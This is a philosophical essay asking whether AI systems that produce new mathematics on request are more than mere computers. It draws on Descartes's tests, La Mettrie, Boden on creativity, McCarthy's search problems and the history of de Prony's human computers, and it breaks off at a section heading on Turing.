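# Whether the Line Between Automation and Intelligence Can Be Drawn by What a Machine Can Be Asked to Do

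## The argument, the reply and the terms they use

Automation means having a machine carry out a task that a person did or could do. A loom that weaves cloth and a program that adds up a payroll are both examples, and few people would call either intelligent. Intelligence has no agreed definition, and philosophers and engineers have disagreed for almost four centuries about whether a machine could have it. Mathematics has a special place in that disagreement because it includes both some of the most mechanical work that people do in their heads, such as long division, and work that seems to follow no set procedure, such as finding a new proof.

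For a long time, machines took over little beyond mechanical work. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) observe that earlier automation in science mostly affected secondary matters such as communicating results, whereas current AI automates large portions of the creative process. Most of these systems are large language models, neural networks that engineers train to predict what comes next in a text and then train further to answer questions and solve problems. In 2026 such models helped to settle several famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was proposed in 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers.

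Some people conclude that a system able to do this is no longer just a computer. Others answer that people are machines too, so being a machine does not rule out intelligence.

### The argument in premises

Call a device a *mere computer* if it only carries out steps that someone has laid down for it. The argument then runs:

1. A mere computer does only what someone has told it how to do.
2. People who ask a system for new, creative mathematics do not tell it how to produce any.
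3. Some systems deliver such mathematics when asked.
4. So those systems are not mere computers.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, so this section reconstructs it from its parts. The mathematicians Hadari and Koberda (2026) come closest to making it in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*. They write that people have traditionally understood computation either as an abstraction or as a process "for accomplishing predetermined tasks", and that modern AI systems display mathematical behaviour "neither explicitly programmed nor fully understood by their creators". But they do not draw the argument's conclusion. They still describe AI as computation, organised on an enormous scale, and they argue against treating it as a rival mathematician. The claim about delivery comes from the number theorist Arul Shankar. Commenting on a proof by one of OpenAI's systems,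 he said that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas", as Physics World reports. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, draws the underlying contrast between the sums that machines have done better than people for decades and the "pure mathematical reasoning" at which they may now do better too.

The weak point is the phrase "told how". A child who asks a pocket calculator for the square root of 7 does not tell it how to find one either, but an engineer did. So it isn't enough that the asker gave no steps. For the conclusion to follow, nobody at all can have laid them down. (Ada Lovelace's sentence of 1843 about what Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do, an ancestor of the opening premise, raises the same question of who does the telling.)

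Whether a language model is a mere computer depends on what counts as a step. Programmers wrote the arithmetic that the model performs and the training procedure that sets the numbers in it. They did not write the steps of the model's proofs, and could not have done so for a theorem that nobody had proved. Asvin G., in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, describes the change as a shift from mechanising the execution of intellectual work to mechanising the learning of it. Anyone who counts the arithmetic as the steps will keep calling the model a mere computer whatever it proves, unlike someone who counts the steps of the proof. The premises do not settle which way of counting is right.

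### The reply, and three senses of "machine"

The neuroscience blogger Neuroskeptic makes an argument close to the reply. In *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, Neuroskeptic (2026) calls AI "just a set of computer programs, electrons in semiconductors", notes that it nonetheless proved the Riemann hypothesis, and concludes that a thing can inspire awe without being mysterious. Neuroskeptic had planned to argue that the human mind, too, will probably get a mechanical explanation that does not make it look simpler than it is.

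People who reply in this way can accept the argument's premises and its conclusion. They reject the assumption, usually made alongside it, that nothing can be both a machine and intelligent, so that an AI system would have to stop being a machine before anyone could call it intelligent. If people are both, that assumption is false. But the reply gives no reason to call any particular machine intelligent, since a washing machine is a machine too. It also doesn't imply that people are mere computers, since nobody laid down the steps of human thought.

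The supposed contrast between a mere computer and an intelligence can also fail because a system might be more than the first without being the second. Following an article by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues, Bumpus (2026) holds in *Thinking Hard Above AI* that language models are a new kind of cultural and social technology, and are not intelligent agents any more than other such technologies are.

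How much the reply establishes depends on what "machine" means in it.

In the *physical* sense, a machine is anything whose behaviour follows from physical causes. This includes thunderstorms and potatoes, and it includes people unless some part of the mind lies outside physics. Most scientists would readily agree that people are machines in this sense, but that implies nothing about what thinking requires.

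In the *computational* sense, a machine is anything whose behaviour a Turing machine could compute. A Turing machine is the mathematical model of step-by-step calculation by fixed rules that the British mathematician Alan Turing devised in the 1930s. To call people machines in this sense is to claim that some set of rules, however long, would reproduce what a person does. This is the most definite form of *mechanism about the mind*, the thesis that human thinking is the working of a machine. Turing was sympathetic to it. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio lecture, Turing (1951) defended the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains", arguing that if the word "brain" fits any machine, it fits any digital computer. People dispute whether the word does fit any machine. Hadari and Koberda assume only that the brain, "whatever more it may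 be", supports some physical computation, so they do not rely on a full computational theory of the mind. One can also grant that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour but deny that it would thereby be thinking, on the ground that simulating a process need not amount to carrying it out.

In the *artefact* sense, a machine is something that someone built for a purpose. The reply is probably false in this sense, because parents do not design their children and evolution has no purposes. Turing (1950), in the paper that introduced his imitation game, wished "to exclude from the machines men born in the usual manner", but found the exclusion hard to define. He considered requiring that the engineers all be of one sex, then noticed that someone might rear a complete person from a single skin cell, which he thought would be a great feat of biology but not a case of building a thinking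 machine. He also wanted to admit machines whose makers, having built them largely by experiment, cannot satisfactorily describe how they work. Language models fit that description well. By Turing's standard, the makers' ignorance of how a system works is no reason to stop calling it a machine.

People who say "it's only a machine" usually mean an artefact that follows steps laid down for it. The reply "so are you" is easy to defend only if "machine" means a physical system, so the two sides can argue for a long time without contradicting each other. To persuade someone who doubts that *computers* can be intelligent, the reply has to claim that people are machines in the computational sense, and that claim needs its own defence.

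### Three kinds of request

The argument turns on what the asker leaves out, and requests differ a good deal in this respect.

An *instruction* states the steps. For example, an instruction for finding the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462 is to divide the larger by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is 0. The remainders are 147, 21 and 0, and the answer is the last one before 0, which is 21. A person who can divide will reach it even without knowing why the method works.

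A *checkable task* gives no steps but comes with a test for success. Asvin G. discusses the task of proving that dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cannot cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. Trying arrangements one by one is nearly useless, since each failure rules out only that arrangement. The proof is that every domino covers one light square and one dark one, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Anyone can check this in a minute, but the request need not mention colour, and a solver who thinks only about placing dominoes will never find the proof.

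An *open task* gives neither steps nor a test: find something interesting about the prime numbers.

The idea behind the checkable task belongs to John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy (1956), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, gave the name "well-defined" to problems that come with a test for any proposed answer. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps; given a wrong one, it may run on forever. Because a Turing machine can perform any such test, McCarthy could treat problem-solving as running a function backwards. Write $f_m(n)$ for the output of the $m$-th Turing machine when its input is the number $n$. The solver receives $m$ and a target $r$, and has to find an $n$ for which

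$$f_m(n) = r.$$

We can put a theorem in this form by numbering all possible texts, choosing a machine $m$ that prints 1 when text number $n$ is a valid proof of the theorem, and setting $r = 1$. In *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, McCarthy (1982) recalled writing the paper in the summer of 1952 to clarify what "problem" means. He added that its methods, which work backwards from the test and use no other knowledge, had not seemed promising even then.

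McCarthy pointed out that one simple machine will solve every well-defined problem that has a solution. The machine applies the problem's test to each number in turn. Because some tests never finish, it runs each one for a limited number of steps and returns later to run it for more. If no solution exists, the machine never stops. McCarthy compared the procedure to hunting for a proof by "checking in some order all possible English essays".

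This machine is a difficulty for the argument because it is clearly a mere computer, yet it would in principle produce a proof for someone who gave it no steps. A defender can fairly answer that its designer told it how to find a proof, by telling it to try everything. But the defender must then explain why "train on a vast body of text, then generate and test" is not also a way of telling a system how to do something.

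In practice, the machine would take too long. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $10^{143}$ texts of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a system that finds hard proofs within weeks must be narrowing the field somehow. Computer scientists use the term *search* for generating candidates and testing them until one passes. McCarthy complained that his blind versions of search had "no concept of partial success", meaning they could not detect that a candidate was close. Any case for calling a proof-finding system more than a mere computer has to rest on how the system narrows its search, and a request without steps does not reveal that.

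McCarthy also saw that worthwhile problems can lack a test, as when several answers are more or less satisfactory and no one can tell in reasonable time whether a better one exists. Much of the present dispute is about such problems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind that proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Sceptics point to work that can't be tested in this way. *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026) reports a colleague's objection that no AI has independently posed a question on a par with Riemann's. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replies that a question gains that sort of standing through a social process lasting years, while the best models have done independent research-level mathematics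 for less than one year. The reply shows why the objection is not a fair test in 2026, but it doesn't show that models pose good questions. The evidence that they do is thinner, as Hadari and Koberda see far more new theorems than new questions or concepts in the output so far.

### What "creative" and "intelligent" mean

The standard definition of creativity comes from the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) defines it as the capacity to produce ideas or objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable". An idea may be new only to the person who has it, or new in history. A twelve-year-old who compares sleep to knitting up a frayed sleeve, without having read *Macbeth*, is creative in the personal sense, which Boden thinks is the one that matters for understanding how minds work. Personal novelty is hard to establish for a language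 model, since its training text may have contained the idea. A correct proof of a previously unproved theorem avoids this difficulty, because an idea that is new in history is also new to whoever or whatever produced it.

Boden distinguishes three ways of being creative. People combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. They explore an established style of thinking and find something that its rules always allowed. And sometimes they change the rules of the style, so that they can think things they couldn't before. In mathematics, proving a new theorem by known methods would be exploration. Colouring the squares in the domino puzzle looks like a very small case of changing the rules.

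Boden argues that value is the hard part for machines. Programs can easily produce novel images, but a person usually has to pick out the good ones because nobody can state aesthetic values clearly enough for a program to apply them. In better-regulated fields, people can state the criteria, and the program can select the good results itself. This is close to the difference between open and checkable tasks. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct, but a person still has to decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

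Some people would deny that a machine's product is creative, however good it is, because they credit the programmer with the creativity or think the machine has no values with which to judge its work. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, holds that whether computers could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer. The essayist Federico Aschieri answers no, and in *Mechanical Intelligence and Creative Intelligence* distinguishes discovering rules that already exist from pure invention, which only humans manage at present. After AI systems resolved several well-known conjectures, Aschieri felt forced, in *What Is Creativity?*, to adjust "if not my beliefs, at least my terminology", and now grants machines the mechanical kind of intelligence. This amounts to denying that any system has delivered *creative* mathematics, and it implies that much of what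 people have admired in human mathematicians is mechanical too.

There are two rival approaches to defining "intelligent". One is based on achievement and counts a system as intelligent to the extent that it succeeds at tasks that require intelligence from people. Klowden and Tao define artificial intelligence in roughly this way, as tools for "increasingly complex cognitive tasks", many of which only humans used to perform. They also describe how chess was a respectable measure of intelligence until programs beat the masters by mechanically exploring possible moves, after which people largely dropped it. People often stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the *AI effect*.

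The other definition, under which intelligence depends on how a result is achieved, would justify some of the AI effect, so not all of it need be bad faith. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI does not think or reason as humans do and discusses better ways to measure machine cognition. Asvin G. offers a more specific criterion, which is whether the solver makes new concepts while solving a problem. Many people had tried to find a walk through Königsberg that crossed each of its seven bridges exactly once. The mathematician Leonhard Euler instead counted the bridges at each piece of land. A walker who enters a place must also leave it, except at the start and the finish, so at most two places can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four did, so no such walk exists. A program that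 tried every route would reach the same answer without the concept, but would have to start again for the next city. Asvin G.'s judgement that AI systems could not yet take Euler's step predates the results of late 2026, but the criterion does not depend on that judgement.

Defining intelligence by process requires knowing what the right process is. "We don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math," the mathematician Daniel Litt told Nature, and he left open whether people owe their creativity to some "secret sauce" that nothing else has. To get around this problem, McCarthy suggested in the 1956 paper that perhaps a machine thinks if and only if the most concise description of its behaviour includes statements such as "It now believes Pythagoras' theorem". A phonograph record of someone reciting the proof would fail this test, even though it reproduces the proof perfectly, because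 attributing beliefs to the record would not help anyone predict what it will do when the question changes.

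## Descartes's two tests for machines and La Mettrie's answer

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes imagined a machine comparable to McCarthy's phonograph. It had a human form and spoke when someone touched it. It would ask what the person wanted if touched in one spot, and cry out that it was hurt if touched in another. He thought an engineer could build such a machine, but that nobody could build one that arranged its words to suit whatever anyone said to it, "as men of the lowest grade of intellect can do".

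The passage follows a long account of the body as a machine made by God. Descartes explained the heartbeat, digestion and muscle movement mechanically, and he held that nobody could tell a well-made mechanical ape from a real one. But he thought "two most certain tests" would distinguish a mechanical human being from a real one.

Descartes's first test is conversation, in which a machine would have to give replies that fit whatever someone has just said. Producing words is not enough, since magpies and parrots do that. The replies don't have to be spoken, because people born deaf and unable to speak invent signs to make themselves understood.

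The second test is about action. A machine might do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion. He pointed out that a clock measures time more exactly than any person. If doing one thing better than people proved that an animal had a mind, he argued, it would prove that the animal had more reason than people, and the animal should then surpass them at everything. He therefore ruled out in advance any credit for excellence at a single task, so the charge of the AI effect does not apply to him. By his standard, a machine that could only prove theorems would show no more reason than a clock does, however deep the theorems.

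### Why he thought a machine would fail

His reason amounts to a counting argument. A machine's organs, he wrote, need "a particular arrangement for each particular action", so a machine that coped with everything would need as many arrangements as life has situations. Suppose a speaker knows 1,000 words. There are $1000^{10} = 10^{30}$ strings of ten words, and even if only one in a trillion makes sense, that leaves $10^{18}$ remarks that might call for a reply. Descartes called a machine with enough organs for all occasions "morally impossible", which in his day meant impossible for practical purposes but not contradictory. Since even the dullest people can reply, he concluded that something in them is not a mechanism. He held that the rational soul could not arise from matter, so God must have created it separately.

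All of this depends on the premise that each arrangement yields only one action. That premise was already doubtful in the 1640s, when Blaise Pascal built a calculator that used the same few wheels to add any two numbers that fitted on its dials. But conversation is very different from addition, and nobody in the seventeenth century could say what sort of arrangement would handle it as generally as Pascal's wheels handled sums.

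### La Mettrie's evidence

The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie (1709–1751) replied in *Man a Machine* (1747). The publisher's summary of the Cambridge edition, La Mettrie (1996), describes the book as a serious, if polemical, attempt to show that thought is the product of the brain alone. La Mettrie distrusted arguments about the soul from people who had never treated a patient, and most of the book consists of medical observations.

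Many of La Mettrie's examples concern illness or injury. A paralysed man asks whether his leg is in bed with him, and a soldier still feels his amputated arm. Disease can turn a genius into an imbecile or an idiot into a wise man. Opium changes what a person wants, and coffee clears a head clouded by wine. Body and soul fall asleep together, so an exhausted soldier snores through cannon fire. To show the effect of food, La Mettrie tells of a Swiss bailiff who was a lenient judge when he fasted but would send the innocent to the gallows after a large dinner.

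La Mettrie then compared species. He held that the brains of four-footed animals have much the same form as ours, but that the human brain is the most folded and the largest in proportion to the body, followed by those of the monkey, the beaver, the elephant and the dog. He also wrongly believed that insects have no brain. He noted that a frog's heart keeps beating for an hour outside the body, and that each piece of a cut freshwater polyp grows into a new polyp within about a week. He took these cases to show that living matter moves by itself and needs no soul. This led to his main claim, that thought is a property of suitably organised matter, like electricity.

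La Mettrie also answered the conversation test directly. Descartes had taken the silence of animals as proof that they have no reason at all. La Mettrie blamed their lack of schooling, and proposed sending an intelligent-looking ape, neither too young nor too old, to Johann Conrad Amman, a doctor who had taught deaf people to speak. He also noted that the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had already built a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck. He thought a mechanical man that could talk would take more skill to build, but could no longer be called impossible.

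The medical evidence is good support for the view that thinking depends in detail on the state of the body. But Descartes had granted nearly as much, writing later in the same book that the mind relies so closely on the bodily organs that medicine was the most likely way to make people wiser. A believer in the soul can say that the brain is the soul's instrument, and that a pianist plays badly on a broken piano. This answer works less well for opium and the bailiff's dinner, since a broken piano doesn't change what the pianist wants to play. The believer can still explain those cases by supposing that the soul takes on the body's appetites, so the evidence doesn't refute belief in the soul, but it favours La Mettrie because his view leads us to expect such cases.

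La Mettrie's answer also does not address Descartes's counting argument. He never described an organisation of matter that could reply to any remark, and he admitted that he did not know how matter comes to feel or think. At most he made it likely that people are machines in the physical sense. Turing supplied what was missing almost two centuries later, when he described a single machine with fixed parts that can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given the right instructions. The variety that Descartes expected in the organs can be in the instructions instead. This removes Descartes's reason for calling a thinking machine impossible, although it leaves open whether any set of instructions would be enough.

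### Where the tests stand now

Language models pass the first test as Descartes wrote it. They reply to the point on any subject that people bring up, including remarks that nobody has made before, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts them among the first artefacts to do so across a wide range of domains. A defender might stress that for Descartes people use words to *declare their thoughts*, and that a model has none to declare. But then an observer would have to know whether something thinks before applying the test, and the test was supposed to settle that. (Turing's imitation game is also a test by conversation, and according to *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), Turing knew of the Cartesian one.)

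Language models' fitting speech doesn't prove that they have reason in Descartes's sense. He treated such speech as a sure sign of reason because he could think of nothing else that would produce it, but training on an enormous body of text can also produce it. Whether or not we take fitting speech as a sign that models reason, he was wrong to predict that machines could never produce it.

The second test is harder to score. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) defends it by arguing that language models often fail badly when the context or setting changes, as Descartes expected of machines. AI systems still fail at things most adults can do, particularly manual work. But Descartes meant such failures to show that a machine has a separate device for each task. A language model uses the same set of numbers to translate, draft contracts and write programs, so failing at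 another task doesn't show that it lacks a device for that task. And if the standard is acting well "in all the occurrences of life", no human meets it either.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) shows mathematically that the procedure a language model uses to generate text, one piece after another, can carry out any computation. A machine can therefore be one instrument for many purposes, which Descartes denied. Training makes the useful procedures easier to call up with ordinary language, but it doesn't create this universality. Universality doesn't make a model good at everything, because some problems are beyond any computer and many others would take far too long.

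### Speech that fits without being caused

Vincent Carchidi, an independent researcher in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, has made the strongest current case that Descartes was right. On this view, the first test requires more than producing apt sentences. In *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, Carchidi (2024) follows the linguist Noam Chomsky in saying that ordinary speech has three features. It is *stimulus-free*, meaning that a situation may elicit a remark but does not cause it. It is *unbounded*, since people do not choose from a fixed list of sentences. It is also *appropriate*, in that listeners recognise it as fitting. Language use is creative only if it has all three features. A smoke alarm is appropriate, and a program that prints random words is unbounded, but neither is creative.

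Chomsky developed the idea of stimulus-freedom in 1959 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had tried to explain speech as a response to stimuli. Someone who sees a red chair may say "red", or "chair", or that an aunt used to own one, or nothing. Skinner could always name a feature of the scene as what had controlled the remark, but only after hearing it, so his explanation predicted nothing. Carchidi concludes that human speech is neither determined by the situation nor random, yet appropriate to it.

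In Carchidi's view, models are different because anyone can identify what triggers them. They produce output when they receive input and otherwise do nothing. Carchidi's *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* (2025) also cited their persistent errors as a sign that they do not connect words with meanings. The 2026 preprint *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* relies much less on errors, which is wise because they have been disappearing quickly. It grants that models have remarkable "productive" capacities, and that they can even disprove a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, but denies that this is creativity. It adds that this would not be creativity even if the model knew that its disproof was correct.

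This is a much stricter sense of "creative" than Boden's, which does not refer to causes. By this standard, no system has delivered creative mathematics on request, and the argument from new mathematics fails at its third premise. But the quality of the mathematics would then be irrelevant, and a model that proved every open conjecture would be no closer to being creative than a pocket calculator. Not all Cartesians were this strict. Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes whom Carchidi quotes at length, wrote in 1668 that it would be unreasonable to deny a mind to a body whose signs were independent of its state, agreed with his own and gave him relevant ideas that he had not had before. A model that gives a mathematician an unfamiliar idea meets at least the third of these conditions.

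One obvious reply is that a person's speech has causes too. The philosopher Georges Rey, whom Carchidi cites as an opponent, holds that speech is as "compelled" as the motions of a machine. On this view, the causes lie in the speaker's brain as well as the surroundings, and there are too many to track. Carchidi answers that this assumes what is in dispute, and that even a complete map of the brain's activity would not explain why the words suit the occasion. The first objection is fair. But failing to find a cause is weak evidence that none exists, and La Mettrie's patients provide some evidence that speech does have causes.

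Carchidi also judges people and models by different standards. The puzzle about people is why they say one thing and not another, but the stimulus Carchidi identifies for models is the arrival of an input, whatever its content. This explains only why a model produces something, not what it will write about the red chair. By the same standard, one can predict that a polite person will answer a question. An engineer who knew the prompt, the model's numbers and any random choices could in principle recompute the output exactly, and nobody can do that for a person. But this contrast may reflect how little we know about brains. Carchidi concedes that science may one day explain ordinary speech, and people would not become less creative if it did.

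The remaining claim is that a model speaks only when someone prompts it. AI agents make this claim harder to defend. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Agents now work for days on one request, and what an agent writes on the third day may answer an error message that the person who made the request never foresaw. Carchidi replies that the whole chain still begins with a human instruction. The preprint discusses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where agents wrote over 120,000 posts within days and discussed founding a religion called Crustafarianism. People had registered these agents and told them to post, and a timer known as a "heartbeat" kept prompting them to take part, so they were less spontaneous than they looked.

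Moltbook is poor evidence of spontaneity. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) provides cleaner evidence. It gave agents a memory and a loop that fed their own output back to them, but no task. The agents carried on without outside intervention, and their behaviour showed patterns that held across models and repeated runs. Carchidi could say that the loop is now the stimulus. But if a system's own last thought counts as an external stimulus, then a person lying awake at night is under stimulus control too. Models seem to wait for prompts because of how people set them up, and it is hard to believe that adding a timer could give a mind to a system that lacked one.

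A narrower version of Carchidi's point still holds. The preprint reviews a published catalogue of eighteen agent designs and finds that in every one the agent serves goals that people gave it or that it inferred from them. People, by contrast, often choose their own problems, including problems that nobody wants solved. This difference matters little for checkable tasks, where the asker supplies the goal whether the solver is a person or a program. It matters more for open tasks, where choosing what to pursue is much of the work.

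### Whether a model can have universal concepts

Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, defends a conclusion closer to Descartes's own. Angus Menuge, a philosopher at Concordia University Wisconsin, uses the name "anthropic mechanism" for the thesis that every aspect of a human being has a mechanical explanation. (The name has nothing to do with the company Anthropic.) The paper opposes this thesis and lists five powers that it places beyond models and any other adaptive physical system. Two of them, knowing that something *must* be true and creating what has no precedent, depend on an argument about universal concepts:

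1. A physical system can learn only from particular physical things, such as green leaves or printed examples of an inference.
2. Universals, such as greenness or logical entailment, are not in space or time, so no physical system can interact with them.
3. Without access to universals, nothing can know that a truth holds in every possible case, or conceive of a kind of thing that has never existed.
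4. People do both, so people are not purely physical systems.

Menuge applies this argument to brains as much as to computers. If it is sound, it also defeats the reply that people are machines too.

His main example is *modus ponens*, the rule that from "if P then Q" and "P" one may infer "Q". He argues that a model that has seen the rule work a million times may conclude only that it will probably work again, while a logic student sees that it cannot fail. But the student doesn't learn this by inspecting a million cases, and a machine doesn't have to either. P and Q can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. P is false in two of them, and "if P then Q" is false when P is true and Q is false. Both premises are true only in the remaining combination, where Q is also true. This check covers every pair of statements, and a very short program can run it. Proofs in general can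 cover infinitely many cases in finitely many steps, and models now write them.

Menuge would say that the program has no insight into why the check is sufficient. He may be right, but that is a different objection, which concerns understanding and does not depend on universals. Universals also create a difficulty for his own account. If abstract objects cannot affect physical ones, it is unclear how a student's grasp of entailment ever affects what the student's hand writes in an exam. Saying that an immaterial soul perceives the entailment and then moves the hand only moves the unexplained step elsewhere.

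He also argues that a few rounds of retraining on fallacies would make a model abandon *modus ponens*, whereas a trained student would hold on to it through months of bad arguments. The comparison is uneven because retraining changes the numbers inside the model. The human equivalent is altering the brain, and La Mettrie's cases of genius destroyed by disease suggest that people do not keep their logic through such changes.

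Menuge's examples of unprecedented creation vary in strength. By his account, Leonardo da Vinci arrived at the "aerial screw", an early helicopter design, by reasoning that since there were flying creatures and there were machines, there could perhaps be flying machines. This combines two familiar ideas, which Menuge agrees AI can do. Einstein's curved space-time is a better example because it required giving up a foundational assumption of physics. As evidence that models could not do the same, Menuge cites an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained a model on its own output. By the ninth generation, a text about English architecture was full of references to jackrabbits. This happens when nobody separates good output from bad. In mathematics a proof checker can separate them, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether models can make progress there.

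Menuge also proposes his own test, in which an AI system receives only what it could take in from the physical world, as people do through their senses. It passes if it ever invents a coherent imaginary world governed by different principles. He conjectures that it would fail. Nobody has run this test, since language models learn from human writing, including stories. But the writers he has in mind would not qualify either. J. R. R. Tolkien, for example, had spent years reading Old English and Norse literature before he published anything about Middle-earth.

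## The people who were called computers

Descartes and La Mettrie argued about machines that nobody had built. Offices where people did calculations for a living provide better evidence about which mental work is mechanical. Their job title was "computer", a word that referred mainly to people until the middle of the twentieth century, as the historian Lorraine Daston points out in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2017).

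The best known of these offices opened in Paris during the French Revolution. The new metric system divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 degrees, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. The engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce new ones and extend the tables of logarithms, which people used to turn multiplication into addition. He did not expect to live long enough to finish by the usual methods. In an 1824 talk, *On the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometric Tables*, he recalled opening a copy of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on pin-making, where each worker performs one small operation. He decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

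He divided his staff into three groups. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into numbers and wrote the top line of each sheet. Seventy or eighty people, who only had to be able to add, subtract and write legibly, filled in the remaining 99 lines. Each of them did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, and the office calculated everything twice to catch mistakes. Of the roughly 2.3 million numbers in the tables, at most 1 per cent came directly from the formulas.

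### How a sheet turned mathematics into addition

The technique behind the sheets is the *method of differences*, and the square numbers show how it works. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 go up by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those steps themselves always go up by 2. A sheet for squares would look like this:

| Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 |
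| 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 25 | 11 | 2 |

The clerk receives only the top line. To produce the next line, the clerk adds 3 to 1 to get 4, adds 2 to 3 to get 5, and copies the 2. The same additions produce every later line. The clerk never multiplies and doesn't need to know that the left-hand column contains squares.

The method works because $(n+1)^2 - n^2 = 2n + 1$, and $2n + 1$ grows by exactly 2 each time $n$ grows by 1. Cubes need one more column, fourth powers need two more, and so on. Logarithms never reach a column that is exactly constant, but they come close. Near 10,000, the first differences are about 0.00004, and each further column is thousands of times smaller than the one before. De Prony's tables used five columns of differences for most of the logarithms. If a clerk treats the last column as constant, the error is tiny at first but grows down the page, so each sheet needs a new top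 line. Somebody has to use mathematics to work out how many columns and lines are safe, but a clerk can fill in the sheet without it.

The clerk's task is therefore an instruction in the strictest sense, and a clerk who carries it out fits the definition of a mere computer. But that definition can cover all of a person's daily work without covering everything the person can do.

The real office was less orderly than de Prony described. In *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, Roegel (2011) concluded from the manuscripts and staff lists that it probably never had more than 20 or 25 computers at once, though de Prony's own figure had grown to between 150 and 200 by 1832. The work ran from 1793 to 1796, and the tables were never printed as planned. Roegel also found that the instructions left a great deal unspecified, even though additions and subtractions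 seem simple. Cutting a sum to fourteen decimal places, for example, requires a rounding rule. Where the rules had gaps, the clerks must have used their own judgement, which a machine could not have done.

### How calculation lost its standing

Daston argues that calculation sank from an intellectual activity to a mechanical one between about 1800 and 1970. She says the line between "mechanical" and "mental" work had already blurred in de Prony's office, where people calculated with nothing more complicated than quill pens. In her view, the work seemed mechanical because of who was doing it. De Prony had noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from people of "the most limited intelligence", who led an almost automatic existence. Charles Babbage, who later designed engines to replace such workers, often repeated the remark and wrote that their labour "may almost be termed mechanical".

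Daston's other evidence comes from later offices. Edwin Dunkin began work as a computer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen, filling in printed forms from eight in the morning until eight at night. By the early 1930s, the office that produced Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, a book of astronomical tables for navigators, was replacing its "old-time highly-paid computers" with lower-paid workers using calculating machines, among them half a dozen unmarried women. Women with college degrees earned much less than men with the same education, which Daston thinks was the main reason such offices hired them.

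The reputation of people with a gift for mental arithmetic also fell. Biographers had treated the childhood calculations of Euler, Gauss and Ampère as early signs of genius, but by the late nineteenth century such feats had become vaudeville acts. In the 1890s, the psychologist Alfred Binet tested a calculating prodigy against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store. The best cashier won at multiplying by small numbers, but the prodigy beat all four on problems with more digits. Binet concluded that prodigies were remarkable for their memory and attention.

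This evidence supports a loss of standing better than it supports cheap labour as the original cause. In the salary lists that Roegel reproduces for the autumn of 1794, five probable members of the third group are in the same pay class as Charles Haros, a mathematician who worked on the formulas. One computer, Louis Saget, got a rise in 1795 after arguing that he calculated 200 logarithms a day and was among the best. At five additions per logarithm, that matches de Prony's figure of 1,000 operations. De Prony's remark about limited intelligence is also weak evidence, because he gave no figures and made it almost thirty years after the event. Dunkin's career doesn't fit a simple decline either. He became president of the Royal Astronomical Society, and Daston herself says that computing at Greenwich had not yet become mechanical in any sense.

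The prodigies lost their prestige only when calculating machines were spreading, and Daston attributes this partly to the machines. So the claim that calculation lost its standing before any machine did it rests mostly on the evidence from de Prony and Babbage. That evidence does show that the habit behind the AI effect can start without a machine.

People had both a snobbish reason and a good one to change their minds about calculation. The sheets proved that someone could produce a correct logarithm without understanding logarithms, so a correct logarithm was no longer evidence of understanding. But the work still took effort. Greenwich computers rebelled in 1837 when their superiors tried to add an hour to their day, and a French railway manager obsessed with efficiency thought six and a half hours was the most anyone could spend punching cards for a calculating machine.

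The need for mathematical judgement remained. Daston thinks de Prony's middle group deserves more attention than it usually gets, because its members broke difficult formulas into simple steps. The *Nautical Almanac* shows how much work this can be. Its superintendent, Leslie Comrie, recalled that he used to tell one employee, a Mr Doaken, to "Do the Moon Transit", and would receive pages ready for the printer four or five months later. After the machines arrived, six or seven people did the same job using 100 to 120 sets of instructions, and preparation made up 20 or 30 per cent of the total work. Comrie could leave the steps out of his request only because Doaken already knew them or could work them out.

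### Turing's analysis of a person calculating

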